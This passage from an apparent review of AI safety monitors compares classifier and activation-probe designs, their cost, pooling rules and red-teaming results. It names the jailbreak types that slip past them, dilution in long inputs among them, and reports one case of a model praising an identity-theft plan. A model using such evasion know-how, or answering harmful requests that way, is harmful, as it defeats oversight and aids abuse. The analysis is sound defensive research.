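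|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, relative to the old input and output pair | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-teaming queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The production system is over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. It ran in shadow mode on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, judging exchanges without blocking them. It flagged 0.05% of requests, a slightly higher rate than the two earlier systems had. Some of its flags may have been correct.

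Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single attack that works on all eight test questions. Such an attack was therefore hard for these participants to find in that time, but one may still exist. Red-teamers in the same programme had also found no attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

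The numbers are also small. If universal attacks were as easy to find as they were against the old pair of classifiers, 198,000 queries would still turn up none about a third of the time. The single high-risk vulnerability is also weak evidence that the production system is more robust than the cascade before it. If the two were equally easy to break, the production system would have had at most one of the six vulnerabilities about half the time. The large reduction in compute is much better established than any gain in robustness. The tests also did not measure how detection changes as harmless text accumulates.

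### From token scores to a verdict

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of these probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

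A probe that scores every token still needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into one verdict. Averaging treats all tokens equally. Softmax weighting gives higher-scoring tokens more influence:

pooled score = ( sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) × *s*ⱼ ) / ( sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) ).

Maximum pooling keeps only the highest score. A compromise averages the scores within short windows and takes the highest of those averages.

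Suppose ordinary tokens score −1, each token of a ten-token harmful passage scores 4, and the filter flags pooled scores above 0. The last column shows a harmless input in which one stray token scores 4.

| Pooling rule | Passage in 40 tokens | Passage in 10,000 tokens | Passage in 1,000,000 tokens | Stray token in 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
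| Softmax-weighted | 3.90 | −0.35 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

Softmax weighting delays the loss of a harmful passage's signal as inputs grow longer but does not prevent it, for the same reason that attention dilutes inside a guard model. Taking the maximum score preserves the signal, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, about 59% of harmless 900,000-token inputs would trigger a flag.

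The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested are more elaborate. Most first pass the activations through a small neural network, and their softmax-weighted version is an attention probe. As *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) explains, such a probe learns its weights separately instead of taking them from the token scores. The results on long prompts follow the same pattern as the example:

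| Probe | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Softmax-weighted (attention probe) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The last row shows that a softmax-weighted probe can handle long inputs if it is trained on them, but this training cost 22 times as much. The researchers set the thresholds without using long prompts. A longer input lowers an average score and raises a maximum score, so adjusting the threshold for length might avoid some of these errors. The table therefore shows how each probe fails at a fixed threshold, not how well its scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

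*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some support from another task, detecting false statements in models' answers with similar probes. On one model, maximum pooling gave an AUC 8.1 points higher than averaging when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points higher when the limit was 1,024.

### Local passages and whole conversations

Taking the highest token score resembles the component rule, but a token's activation can reflect everything before it, so the limit on part-level rules does not apply directly. The long prompts do not test whether the activation records that two distant facts belong together, because each prompt contains one complete harmful request.

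A set of invented conversations comes closer to testing distributed intent. They begin innocently or ambiguously and become openly malicious over several turns, so even this isn't a pure test. The probe that missed 3% of attacks in long prompts missed 26% of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard model with a written instruction, missed 14%, but it flagged 20% of harmless conversations about security, compared with the probe's 11%. Better pooling evidently helps more with short harmful passages in long texts than with harm that develops over a conversation.

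Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. Prompts with low probe scores pass, those with high scores are flagged, and Flash decides the rest. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the probe cannot block anything without the strong classifier's input. Letting the probe decide the clear cases saves computation, but nothing corrects its confident false alarms. One such cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

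Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, but determined attackers can still get past them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The study tested only prompts, so it could not measure whether reading the reply would have caught more.

### Warning the protected model

A check can also pass on what it found. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, place a short safety report before the user's prompt, so that the protected model reads the warning before it answers. They compare two ways to write it:

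- A single-pass guard, Qwen3Guard with four billion parameters, labels the prompt safe, controversial or unsafe. The system refuses unsafe prompts and adds a report with the label and risk categories to the others.
- An agent examines the prompt in several steps. It can call tools that extract people, objects and their relations, search for known jailbreak patterns, or run other classifiers. It collects the results until it has enough evidence, then blocks the prompt or writes a longer report.

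Each tool receives the full prompt, so the agent can combine several kinds of evidence from different parts of it without splitting it. The extract-and-evaluate monitor for agent transcripts also gathers evidence before judging it, but it copies out passages instead of running tests on them.

The next table gives the attack success rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking on one set of harmful requests:

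| Type of attack | No defence | Single-pass guard | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to cited authorities | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguised request that the model reconstructs | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Manipulation of the model's safety reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

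The agent did better than the guard in nearly every row, with the largest gap on the disguised requests, whose meaning emerges only when the model puts the pieces together. But Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains no recognised phrase of refusal, so harmless replies can count as successes. The 82% in the first row represents almost no harm, because the undefended replies had an average harm rating of 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means a refusal or a safe answer. The disguised requests did draw harmful replies, with an average rating of 3.18 that fell to 2.33 with the guard and to 1.00 and 1.07 with the two agents.

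The comparison also changes both the model and the method. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-20b are much larger than the guard, so they might have done better even in a single pass. Running the same model in a single pass and as an agent would show how much the evidence-gathering adds. Xu and colleagues also did not vary the amount of harmless text, so their results do not show whether the agent resists dilution.

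The guard's reports average about 28 tokens, compared with about 303 for the DeepSeek agent and 186 for the gpt-oss agent. These figures understate the difference in computation because they leave out the tool calls and the agent's repeated runs. Xu and colleagues do not report the delay in seconds. They also do not report a false-positive rate for harmless prompts, so part of the agent's advantage could come from refusing more prompts of every kind.

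An example from Xu and colleagues shows the risk of a wrong report. A request for identity-theft methods was framed as teaching material, and the guard labeled it safe. The protected model then praised the user's plan. When the model instead received the DeepSeek agent's report, which labeled the request suspicious, it answered cautiously. The gpt-oss agent blocked the request outright. Xu and colleagues tested the guard and the agent only as alternatives. Sending the agent only the prompts that the guard labels controversial would take less compute, but the agent would not have received this request because the guard labeled it safe.
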